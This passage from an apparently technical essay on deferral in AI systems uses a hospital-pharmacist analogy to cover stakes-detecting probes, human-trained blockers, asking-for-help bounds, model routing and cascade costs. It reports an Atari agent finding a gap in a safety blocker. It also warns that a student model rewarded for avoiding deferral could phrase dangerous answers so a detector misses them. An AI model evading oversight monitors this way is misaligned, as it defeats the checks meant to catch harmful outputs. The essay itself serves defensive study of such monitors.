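Suppose the student is wrong 0.1% of the time, the pharmacist is wrong 0.01% of the time, and each deferral takes twenty minutes of the pharmacist's time, which we count as 1 unit. The student should then defer when the harm of an error, $h$, is above $1/0.0009$, or about 1,100 units, which is equivalent to losing about 370 hours of the pharmacist's time. A vitamin mix-up with a harm of 10 is far below this threshold. For a potassium overdose with a harm of 100,000, deferring reduces the expected harm by 90 units and uses 1 unit of the pharmacist's time.

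If the pharmacist is no more likely than the student to be right about a new drug, deferring to the pharmacist is not justified, however harmful a mistake would be, and the hospital needs a different safeguard.

But the rule now depends on error rates too small to measure easily. It takes about 3,000 checked answers with no errors to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%. Those answers also have to be to high-stakes questions, since the student may do worse on them. If 20 of the hospital's 1,000 weekly questions are high-stakes, collecting 3,000 takes almost three years, and by then the amplification loop has probably replaced the student. Showing that the pharmacist's error rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 answers, or 10,000 hours of the pharmacist's work.

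A cautious hospital can instead use the highest error rate that is plausible given its checks, which is about $3/n$ after $n$ checks with no errors. After 300 such checks this rate is 1%, and deferral is worthwhile once the harm exceeds about 100, rather than 1,100. With so little evidence, the hospital defers nearly every high-stakes question, however confident the student is, so it has to recognise which questions are high-stakes.

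### Detecting stakes inside or outside the student

A student's confidence doesn't measure how serious an error would be. It can be equally confident about the vitamin and the potassium, and ordinary distillation doesn't train it to treat them differently, because the loss weights errors on both equally.

Judging the stakes of an input is often easier than answering it. Someone who doesn't know the right dose of potassium can still see that a mistake would be serious. Training data for a stakes detector is therefore fairly cheap, because labellers don't have to work out the right answers.

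A detector inside the student is a probe on its activations. Like the correctness probes described earlier, it adds almost no computation but needs retraining for each new student. It can also fail when the student misunderstands the input. If the student misreads the abbreviation for a cancer drug as the name of a vitamin, its activations may represent a harmless question, so the probe misses the danger when the student is about to give a dangerous answer.

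An outside detector can be a separate model that reads the question and the student's proposed answer. It takes more computation, but it can be reused with other students and is less likely to repeat their misreadings. A list of dangerous drugs can also work as an outside detector. Anyone can inspect the list, but it will miss a usually safe drug that is dangerous for a particular patient.

The detector's usefulness, like that of any deferral rule, depends on how often it misses questions that the student gets wrong. If it misses 10% of high-stakes questions overall but half of the ones the student gets wrong, it only halves the number of harmful answers.

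### Probes for high-stakes interactions

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a detector that reads Llama-3.3-70B's internal activations. They counted an interaction as high-stakes if its text indicated that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

GPT-4o wrote all the training examples. When the team asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied on words that gave away the stakes. The team then had it invent situations first and write messages about each one in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They discarded messages with ambiguous stakes and those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

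Their preferred probe gives each token $s$, with activations $\mathbf{a}_s$, a score for how high-stakes it looks and a weight $w_s$ for how much it should count:

$$\kappa = \sigma\Big(\sum_s w_s\,\theta_v^\top \mathbf{a}_s\Big), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{\theta_q^\top \mathbf{a}_s}}{\sum_r e^{\theta_q^\top \mathbf{a}_r}}.$$

The team tested the probe on six existing datasets, including medical transcripts, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to use software tools. Its average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as for separate language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of low-stakes messages, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

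At these rates, the probe would catch about 9 of the hospital's 20 high-stakes questions a week and raise 10 false alarms. A lower cutoff would catch more but also raise more false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% is acceptable if a second system checks the flagged inputs. Without that check, a 30% rate would send the pharmacist almost 300 ordinary questions a week.

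Real use would probably be harder than these tests because the team removed ambiguous messages from the test sets too. GPT-4o supplied the labels for both training and testing, so a probe that merely reproduced GPT-4o's labels would score well. People who labelled some of the messages mostly agreed with those labels.

The probe's main advantage is that it needs little computation, about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token compared with 16 billion for a classifier with 8 billion parameters. That comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair for a student that has to process the question anyway. Probes on models smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama also compared well with the separate classifiers, which is encouraging for distilled students.

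McKenzie and colleagues also used the probe as the first stage of a cascade. The probe scored every message. A larger classifier then scored the messages whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the system averaged the two scores for those messages. With an 8-billion-parameter classifier scoring 40% of the messages, the cascade did as well as that classifier did alone on all of them. The cascade came close to matching the best classifier, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with much less computation.

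A hospital shouldn't copy the selection rule. Half of the test messages were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary messages. If only 2% of a hospital's questions are high-stakes, the median falls among the ordinary ones, and the larger classifier should examine the questions with the highest probe scores rather than those near the median.

The probe also mistakenly flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the team removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the scores of serious messages, as did placing a harmful request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona. On a set of messages about mental health, the probe did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers, and the team doesn't know why. The probe improved noticeably after further training on as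 few as 32 labelled messages from the setting where it would be used, so a hospital should label some of its own questions for this training.

### Learning from a person who intervenes

A hospital could also train an outside detector by having a pharmacist watch the student and stop its dangerous answers. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with agents learning to play three Atari games. They chose a catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

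1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever it was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its cutoff low, so that it would block some safe actions but miss as few dangerous ones as possible.
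3. The Blocker then replaced the person while the agent trained at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed badly. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker let this happen, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.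 The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The agent found this gap because its training rewarded getting past the Blocker. If a hospital rewarded its student for answering without deferral while a stakes detector was running, the student could likewise learn to phrase dangerous answers so that the detector missed them. It would be safer to leave the detector out of the student's reward.

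Penalties alone did not make the agents safe. When the researchers penalised a Pong agent for catastrophes but no longer blocked it, it still caused them occasionally. Once it had mostly stopped trying the bad action, it gradually forgot the penalty, and the probability it gave to that action kept varying between $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. A hospital whose student keeps training should therefore keep the detector running even after a long period without errors. The Pong Blocker also worked with several other agents, including one that earlier training had rewarded for causing catastrophes, which suggests that one detector could serve successive students.

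Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost in human time as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time to judge one action, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of actions per catastrophic one. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, or about 4.4 hours. But once an agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

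A good student causes the same problem, because its harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a pharmacist has to check about 120,000 answers to find 120 harmful ones, which takes 40,000 hours at twenty minutes each. To find 120 high-stakes questions, someone only has to read about 6,000 questions, which takes 17 hours at perhaps ten seconds each. Detecting high-stakes questions is therefore much more practical than learning to recognise dangerous errors directly.

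The method also works only for catastrophes that someone can prevent at the last moment, and Saunders and colleagues chose theirs to meet this condition. A wrong dose meets it too, because the hospital can stop the answer before it reaches the nurse. More recent work automates more of the supervision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot-training system in which a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control, though a person can still take over if needed.

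### Asking before an error that cannot be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how an agent can learn when some errors are irreparable. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. If $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, the probability of avoiding it throughout is

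$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

In this product, a 0.1% risk at each of 5,000 steps leaves less than a 1% chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe. The aim is for the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's to shrink to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps. The agent never observes $\mu_t$, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

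Without further assumptions, an agent that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking about one reveals nothing about the others. The agent therefore has to guess in most sections, and in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

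Plaut and colleagues therefore make two assumptions. The mentor's policy $\pi$ must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when errors are harmless. The second assumption, local generalisation, is that what the mentor did in a similar case $x'$ is almost as safe as what they would do now:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It takes the predicted action if the mentor has already taken that action in a case within a distance $\epsilon$ of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor, however confident it is in the prediction. It also sometimes asks at random to collect data for the learning algorithm. Each wrong prediction that the agent acts on adds a risk of at most $L\epsilon$, so $R$ wrong predictions add at most $L\epsilon R$.

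A smaller $\epsilon$ makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more questions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, chose $\epsilon$ to balance the two. If $n$ numbers describe each input, the number of questions then grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

and the bound on the added risk shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million inputs described by one number require about 32,000 questions to the mentor, and the risk bound shrinks to about 3% of its starting size. With ten numbers, the agent asks about 530,000 times, and the bound shrinks only to 53%. The cause is that covering a space with nearby examples takes far more of them as the number of dimensions grows. A medication question needs many more than ten numbers to describe it, so the bound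 promises a hospital little.

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee to settings where an action changes which situations come later, as a surgical robot's first cut does. The agent's average reward still approaches that of a mentor who started from the same place, and the agent gradually stops needing help.

For a distilled student, both assumptions are doubtful. The first fails, like the one behind the zero-error strategy, if the student is too small to copy the amplified system. The second, local generalisation, requires a measure of similarity that reflects what matters for safety. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, the measure must treat the two spots as very different. The agent needs only the distance to its nearest earlier case, but a student that has learned a shortcut, as in the maternity-ward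 example, may judge two questions similar when their safe answers differ.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent whose mentor makes dangerous mistakes may make them too.

This method treats every unfamiliar input as potentially catastrophic, so it needs no stakes detector. It therefore asks the pharmacist about an unfamiliar vitamin as readily as about an unfamiliar heart drug. A hospital with a stakes detector could save the pharmacist's time by requiring closer matches for dangerous drugs than for harmless ones.

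### Sensitive messages in deployed products

Some AI companies already choose a model partly by how sensitive a message is. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. ChatGPT already had a router for general use, and this change added sensitivity as a reason to switch models. In these conversations, users of the faster chat models would be moved to a more capable one.

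By late September, the company was testing the system. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it works message by message and switches only temporarily, either to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive topics.

OpenAI changed the destination within weeks. On 3 October, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions* reported from the company's announcement that sensitive parts of conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant. This model is faster than GPT-5 Thinking but generally less capable. In a support document quoted in BleepingComputer's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant did just as well on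 these questions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes the models that receive rerouted conversations as "safer models" rather than more capable ones. Mental-health experts compared responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The switch was therefore probably an improvement for people who had chosen GPT-4o. Later updates can change the receiving model's advantage. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on its mental-health tests.

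OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and it accepts false alarms to catch more of them. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Out of a million messages, it would flag about 450 correctly and 1,000 wrongly. These false alarms are tolerable when flagged messages go to another model, because the system reroutes only about one message in 700. If a person had to read every flagged message, the false alarms would take up most of their time.

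Checking messages one at a time can also miss danger that is apparent only from earlier messages. OpenAI later introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from earlier conversations into later ones when there is a serious safety concern.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the model's skills in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry could help people build cyberattacks or dangerous weapons. When a classifier blocks a request in one of these areas, a less capable Opus model can answer instead. Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger the switch even if the user's message is harmless.

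Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledges that the fallback leaves Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Fortune (2026) also describes a switch to a less capable model for some requests about building frontier AI. Anthropic made this switch visible to users only after AI researchers complained. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have a similar fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Users can turn off the automatic switch. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and users can rewrite the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

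The two companies are guarding against different harms. A bad answer may hurt a person in distress, so a better model reduces the harm. But a better model would help someone planning an attack do more harm, and the stakes-weighted rule would wrongly send the attacker's request to that model. McKenzie and colleagues' probe covers both kinds of harm, since its high-stakes messages include medical questions and requests for help with crimes. A hospital using such a probe would therefore need a second check to distinguish a nurse asking about a dangerous opioid dose from someone posing as a nurse to obtain the drug.

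## What deferral costs

Christiano wants an aligned AI system to be nearly as efficient as any unaligned one that someone could build instead. If aligned systems are much less efficient, the developers who accept the most risk will have the most efficient systems, and preventing that would take agreement among companies and countries. He aims for a modest overhead that doesn't grow as AI becomes more capable, though he suspects society could cope if aligned systems cost 10% more, or maybe even twice as much.

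The scheme relies on distillation to meet this standard. According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a deployed student is just another learned model, so it should be able to compete with models trained in other ways. The post is less definite about the cost of training. The argument that the student can compete assumes that the slow system runs only during training. Deferral also runs it after deployment, so every deferred question gives up some of what distillation saved.

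### The cost of one deferral

If the student's answer costs $c_S$, the stronger system's answer costs $c_A$, and the student defers a share $r$ of questions, the average cost per question is

$$c_S + r\,c_A.$$

The student runs on every question, including the ones it defers, so its cost is added to every question. Dou and colleagues point out that a cascade is therefore cheaper than always using the stronger system only if the student keeps more than a share $c_S/c_A$ of the questions, where $c_S$ and $c_A$ are the costs per question of the student and the stronger system. In their example, the student costs 1, the stronger system costs 2.7, and the student keeps 80% of questions, so the average cost is 1.54, a saving of 43%. This saving illustrates the formula and isn't a measured result.

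In the hospital, the student takes one second per question and the pharmacist takes 1,200. At a deferral rate of 10%, the average is 121 seconds, about a tenth of the pharmacist's time but 121 times the student's. To keep the average within 10% of the student's time, the hospital could defer only one question in 12,000, or about one every twelve weeks. Even if the average were allowed to double to two seconds, the hospital could defer less than one question a week.

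This comparison is somewhat unfair to deferral, because a hospital that used the student alone would also pay for the student's mistakes. But it shows that a system can cost much less than the pharmacist and still be far from competitive in Christiano's sense.

### Deferrals inside deferrals

The formula above treats $c_A$ as fixed. An amplified system is partly made of student calls, though, and those calls may defer too. The following derivation is a simple model rather than a published result. Suppose that a student call costs 1, that each deferral leads to $k$ more student calls, that every call defers with probability $r$, and that splitting up questions and combining the answers costs nothing. The expected cost $C$ of a call is then

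$$C = 1 + rkC, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = \frac{1}{1-rk} \quad \text{if } rk < 1.$$

For $k = 20$, this gives:

| Deferral rate | Cost if subquestions can't defer | Cost if they can | Average cost of a deferred question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 26 |
| 2.5% | 1.5 | 2 | 41 |
| 4% | 1.8 | 5 | 101 |
| 5% | 2 | no finite value | no finite value |

At a 5% deferral rate, each deferral causes one more deferral on average. Every chain of calls still ends, but some are so long that the average length is infinite. At 6%, about one question in 50 starts a chain that never ends.

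In this model, a system can defer up to 2.5% of calls if it may cost twice as much as its student, and about 0.45% if it may cost 10% more. These limits fall as the amplified system makes more calls per deferral. At 1,000 calls, the deferral rate must stay below 0.1% just to keep the average cost finite.

The person's time adds to this. If each deferral also takes $h$ units of work outside the student calls, the average work per question becomes $(1+rh)/(1-rk)$. Suppose the pharmacist spends 1,200 seconds on each deferred question and makes three student calls. At a deferral rate of 10%, the average time per question rises from 121 seconds to 173 if those calls can also defer to a pharmacist.

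The model assumes that the deferral rate is constant and that a call's chance of deferring is independent of whether the question above it was deferred. Both assumptions are probably wrong, because the point of splitting up a question is to make the pieces easier. If $r_0$ is the deferral rate for the original questions, $r_1$ the rate for their subquestions, and so on, then

$$C = 1 + r_0k + r_0r_1k^2 + r_0r_1r_2k^3 + \dots$$

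If the deferral rate starts at 5% and halves at each level, the cost for $k = 20$ is only 2.6. In Christiano's permutation task, a student that is reliable up to seven steps defers a twelve-step question but can answer both of the six-step questions it splits into, so the chain stops after one deferral.

Subquestions can also be harder for the student than a typical question. If a nurse asks about an unfamiliar drug, all twenty subquestions may mention that drug, and most of them may be hard for the student. Suppose the student defers only 1% of nurses' questions but 10% of the subquestions that come from deferred ones, and 10% at each level below that. The average cost is then infinite, because each deferred question leads to an average of two deferred subquestions, each of which leads to two more. A hospital that measured the deferral rate only on nurses' questions would miss this.

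If each student defers to the amplified system it learned from, the chain must end, because each system calls an older student, back to the first round. The chain can still require many calls. After ten rounds with a constant deferral rate and $k = 20$, an input takes an average of 11 student calls if the rate is 5% and 2,047 if it is 10%. The average would be lower if the deferral rate fell over the rounds, but the older students at the end of the chain are also weaker and may defer more.

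A hospital can limit the expense by capping how many times a question may be passed on. When a question reaches the cap, the amplified system has to accept the student's best guess or report that it has no answer. The cap keeps the expense finite, but it affects the questions that the student has found difficult at every level.

### Asking the student several times

Signals such as semantic entropy need several answers from the student before it can decide whether to defer. If the student answers $m$ times and the stronger system costs $\gamma$ times as much as one student answer, the average cost is $m + r\gamma$. Pishehvar and colleagues note that this is cheaper than always using the stronger system only if

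$$\gamma > \frac{m}{1-r}.$$

If the student generates ten samples per input, deferring 10% of inputs costs less than sending all of them to the stronger system only when one call to that system costs more than 11.1 times as much as one student sample. At a 30% deferral rate, the call must cost more than 14.3 times as much.

The pair of Gemma models in the paper's main experiment did not meet this condition. The paper estimates from parameter counts that the large model costs about 12 times as much to run as the small one. At a deferral rate of 56%, where the cascade was most accurate, it cost 16.7 units per question, 39% more than the 12 units for using the large model every time. It would have saved money only at deferral rates below about 17%, where it was less accurate than the large model alone.

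Pishehvar and colleagues first treated the expense of repeated sampling as a basic weakness of the method, then found that they could avoid most of it by taking fewer samples. The AUROC for detecting the small model's errors was about the same with five samples (0.865) as with ten (0.862), but fell to 0.791 with three. At five samples, some settings cost between 9.8 and 11.6 units and were at least as accurate as the large model. These savings are modest, and they depend on parameter count being a fair guide to cost. Actual costs also vary with the hardware and the number of questions it processes at once.

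When the stronger system is much slower than the student model, deferral saves time even if the student defers most questions. The hospital's pharmacist takes 1,200 times as long to answer a question as the student takes to generate one sample. Drawing ten samples per question therefore takes less time overall than sending every question to the pharmacist, unless the student defers more than 99% of them. Going from one sample to ten adds nine seconds per question, which saves time overall if it lowers the deferral rate by more than 0.75 percentage points without increasing errors.

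But the condition compares deferral with always using the stronger system, whereas Christiano's standard compares it with using a fast model alone. Taking ten samples multiplies the student's compute by ten even if it never defers. In the recursive model, where every call inside the amplified system also needs ten samples, the total compute becomes $10/(1-rk)$, or 12.5 instead of 1.25 at a 1% deferral rate. Using a probe or the student's token probabilities would add almost no compute, so a student that makes up most of an amplified system should probably use one of those, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

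### How many models to put in the chain

A hospital could add a larger model between the student and the pharmacist. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested whether such extra stages are worthwhile. He built cascades from a pool of eight language models and tried nine deferral signals on five sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge, obscure facts and code. For each of 500 budgets, he used half the questions to choose the best models and cutoffs, then measured accuracy on the other half.

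Cascades of two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models didn't improve accuracy further in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. Longer cascades have more cutoffs to set, so they can overfit the half of the questions used to set them and do worse on the other half. But overfitting only partly explains the result, because a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions.

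He also derived a rule for setting the cutoffs. At the best setting, the ratio of expected accuracy gain to expected extra cost must be the same for questions at every cutoff. Suppose that deferring slightly more from the student to the larger model would correct three more errors per hour of computing and staff time, while deferring slightly more from the larger model to the pharmacist would correct one. The hospital should then defer more at the first stage and less at the second. With only two models, this is close to the earlier two-model rule, with the cost of a deferral converted into the accuracy that the same money could buy elsewhere.

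Why extra models add so little depends partly on the signal. For a cascade of two models that are right on shares $\pi_S$ and $\pi_A$ of questions, Bouchard shows that the accuracy gained by following a signal instead of deferring at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\big(\text{AUROC}_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\big) - \pi_A(1-\pi_A)\big(\text{AUROC}_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_S$ is the signal's AUROC for the student's answers, and $\text{AUROC}_A$ is its AUROC for the stronger system's answers. A signal that mostly detects questions that are hard for both systems raises both terms. If the student is right 80% of the time and the stronger system 95%, a signal with an $\text{AUROC}_S$ of 0.8 and an $\text{AUROC}_A$ of 0.6 gains 4.3 percentage points. If $\text{AUROC}_A$ is 0.9 instead, the gain is only 2.9 points. This problem matters less when the stronger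 system is nearly always right, because the second term is then small.

Bouchard checked the explanation with simulated signals. When a signal had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five question sets. When the signal also reflected difficulty that the models shared, the gain disappeared, even though the signal's AUROC was still 0.9. The real signals in his two-model cascades had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80.

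These results may not apply to a chain that ends with a person. Bouchard used ordinary language models and varied only the prices of the intermediate ones. The gap between the student's one second and the twenty minutes that a deferred question takes leaves far more room for a middle stage. Suppose the hospital trained a model to predict the pharmacist's decisions, as Christiano and colleagues did, and used it to run the amplified system automatically in 30 seconds. If it settled half of the 10% of questions that the student deferred, the average time would fall from 121 seconds to 64. But it would have to recognise which questions it could answer, and the AUROCs of real signals suggest that it would often misjudge this.

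### What cascades save in practice

Reported savings are hard to compare because researchers measure different costs, as Kolawole and colleagues and Soiffer and colleagues did for their cascades. Even within Burleigh's study, savings ranged from 49% to 81%. The one-step formula, which puts the saving over always using the large model at about $1 - c_S/c_A - r$, helps explain why. The Claude pair deferred only 7% of decisions and saved 76%, which implies that the small model cost about 17% as much as the large one. The small GPT model cost only about 4% as much as its larger partner, but that pair deferred 47% of decisions and saved 49%. A better deferral signal could therefore save much more with the GPT pair, because most of the Claude pair's remaining cost is the small model itself.

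These savings are relative to a large model that a company could afford to run on every question. An amplified system is useful partly because it can be much slower than such a model. Compared with running the amplified system on every question, deferral would save a larger percentage, but the remaining cost would also be larger.

### OpenAI's GPT-5 router

In the best-known attempt to choose between fast and slow models in a consumer product, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that picked a model for each request. Unlike a cascade, this kind of router chooses before any model has answered. It doesn't spend compute on a fast answer that it then discards, but it also can't base its choice on the fast model's uncertainty about that answer.

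Users objected, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to mislead them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company restored the older GPT-4o for pro users, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faulty routing. Anand Chowdhary, a cofounder of an AI sales company, told the magazine, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it.

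Within days of the launch, OpenAI added manual controls. Users could choose "Fast" or "Thinking", or leave the choice to the router with "Auto", which chief executive Sam Altman expected most people to prefer, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. The controls let users correct the router's bad choices, but only if they noticed them.

By December 2025, OpenAI had removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, hundreds of millions of people in total. By default, all their requests would go to GPT-5.2 Instant and none would be deferred to the slower reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes Instant as the fastest and cheapest model in its series, and links the change to people's expectation that a faster product is better.

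This is weak evidence about whether the router chose well, since a company might remove even an accurate router if its users dislike waiting. It does suggest that deferral has drawbacks besides the extra compute. A user notices the delay every time, but often can't tell whether the slow answer corrected a mistake. A nurse who regularly waits twenty minutes for the same answer the student would have given might also start looking for ways to avoid asking the pharmacist.

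### Waiting for an answer

Deferral causes uneven delays, which an average obscures. At a deferral rate of 10%, nine in ten nurses get an answer in a second, while the other waits at least twenty minutes.

The tenth nurse will usually wait longer than that, because the pharmacist may be busy with another question. If questions arrive at random and each takes exactly $s$ minutes, the standard formula for the average time in the queue is

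$$\frac{\rho\,s}{2(1-\rho)},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time that the pharmacist is busy. Suppose one pharmacist works 40 hours a week and the questions all arrive during those hours. At a deferral rate of 5%, a deferred question waits about 7 minutes before the pharmacist starts on it. At 10%, it waits 50 minutes, and at 11%, it waits 110. At 12%, the pharmacist has no spare time at all and the queue grows without limit. A hospital that raises its confidence cutoff slightly to be safer could therefore more than double the delay for every deferred question, including the urgent ones.

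Running calls in parallel shortens delays but does not reduce the total compute. With enough processors, the hospital can run ten samples, or the twenty student calls inside an amplified system, in about the time one takes. Nested deferrals still cause delay, because the system must wait for its slowest subanswer. With 20 independent calls and a deferral rate of 1%, at least one call defers 18% of the time. At a rate of 4%, at least one defers 56% of the time, so more than half of deferred questions would wait for a second round of deferral. An amplified system that makes many calls therefore needs a student that rarely defers, even when compute is plentiful.

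### Deferring more or training a larger student

A hospital that wants fewer errors can train a larger student, or raise the confidence cutoff so that the student defers more questions. A larger student costs more to run on every question, while a higher cutoff adds cost only for the extra questions that are deferred.

Raising the cutoff becomes less efficient as it reaches answers that are more often right. For the 1,000 weekly questions in the earlier table, and supposing for simplicity that the pharmacist is always right, the costs are:

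| Student's confidence | Questions | Errors corrected by deferring | Pharmacist's time | Time per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 33 hours | 33 minutes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 90 | 100 hours | 67 minutes |
| 0.95 | 600 | 48 | 200 hours | 250 minutes |

The 48 errors marked 0.95 take the most deferrals to correct, because the student gives the same confidence to 552 right answers, which would have to be deferred too. A larger student might avoid some of these errors, or at least give them lower confidence.

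A student that takes two seconds per question instead of one saves the hospital time overall if, at the same error rate, it lowers the deferral rate by only 0.083 percentage points, or about one question a week. With the Gemma models, the stronger system costs only 12 times as much as the student, so a student that costs twice as much has to lower the deferral rate by more than 8.3 points to reduce the total cost.

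When the amplified system itself consists of student calls, a more expensive student that defers less can lower the total cost, but only if the current deferral rate is high enough. For $k = 20$ and a rate of 4%, the recursive cost is 5, and a student that costs twice as much per call would lower that total if it deferred less than 3% of the time. At a rate of 1%, the recursive cost is 1.25, so a student that costs 2 per call would be more expensive even if it never deferred.

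The hospital could use two students, a larger one for the nurses' questions and a smaller one inside the amplified system. Or it could use one student with two cutoffs, so that it defers more readily when its answer goes straight to a nurse than when its answer is one of many that a pharmacist will review. That would limit nested deferrals, but it works only if the pharmacist notices wrong subanswers.

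## Training the next student on deferred inputs

By the time the pharmacist has answered a deferred question, the hospital has already paid for the answer. It can also use that answer to train the next student:

1. The student defers a question.
2. The pharmacist answers it, and the nurse gets the answer.
3. The hospital stores the question and answer as a pair.
4. The next student trains on the stored pairs along with the older training data.

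At 100 deferrals a week, the hospital collects 5,200 pairs a year. If the next student can answer similar questions alone, the deferral rate falls.

A student learns more from these pairs than from routine ones. Under the loss $-\log p_S(y)$, each training step raises the score of the correct answer $y$ in proportion to $1 - p_S(y)$. If the student gives that answer a probability of 0.95, this factor is 0.05. At a probability of 0.40, it is 0.60, so the increase is twelve times as large.

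Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) based a second round of training on this idea in *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*. Their models identify the misconception behind a schoolchild's answer in mathematics, and the second round used only the 10.3% of examples that a model had got wrong or only just got right. They found these examples by comparing predictions with the correct labels. But a deferring student model has no labels to compare with, so it picks out only the errors it is already uncertain about.

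### Learning from the student's own mistakes

Some situations arise only because the student made a mistake earlier. A model that learns to drive by copying an expert trains mostly on examples from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, it has few examples of how to recover, so it may drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. If a plain imitator errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in situations the expert reaches, then

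$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

and in some problems the cost really does grow this fast. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a first student on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each one.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new student on the total, and repeat from step 2.

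After enough rounds, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

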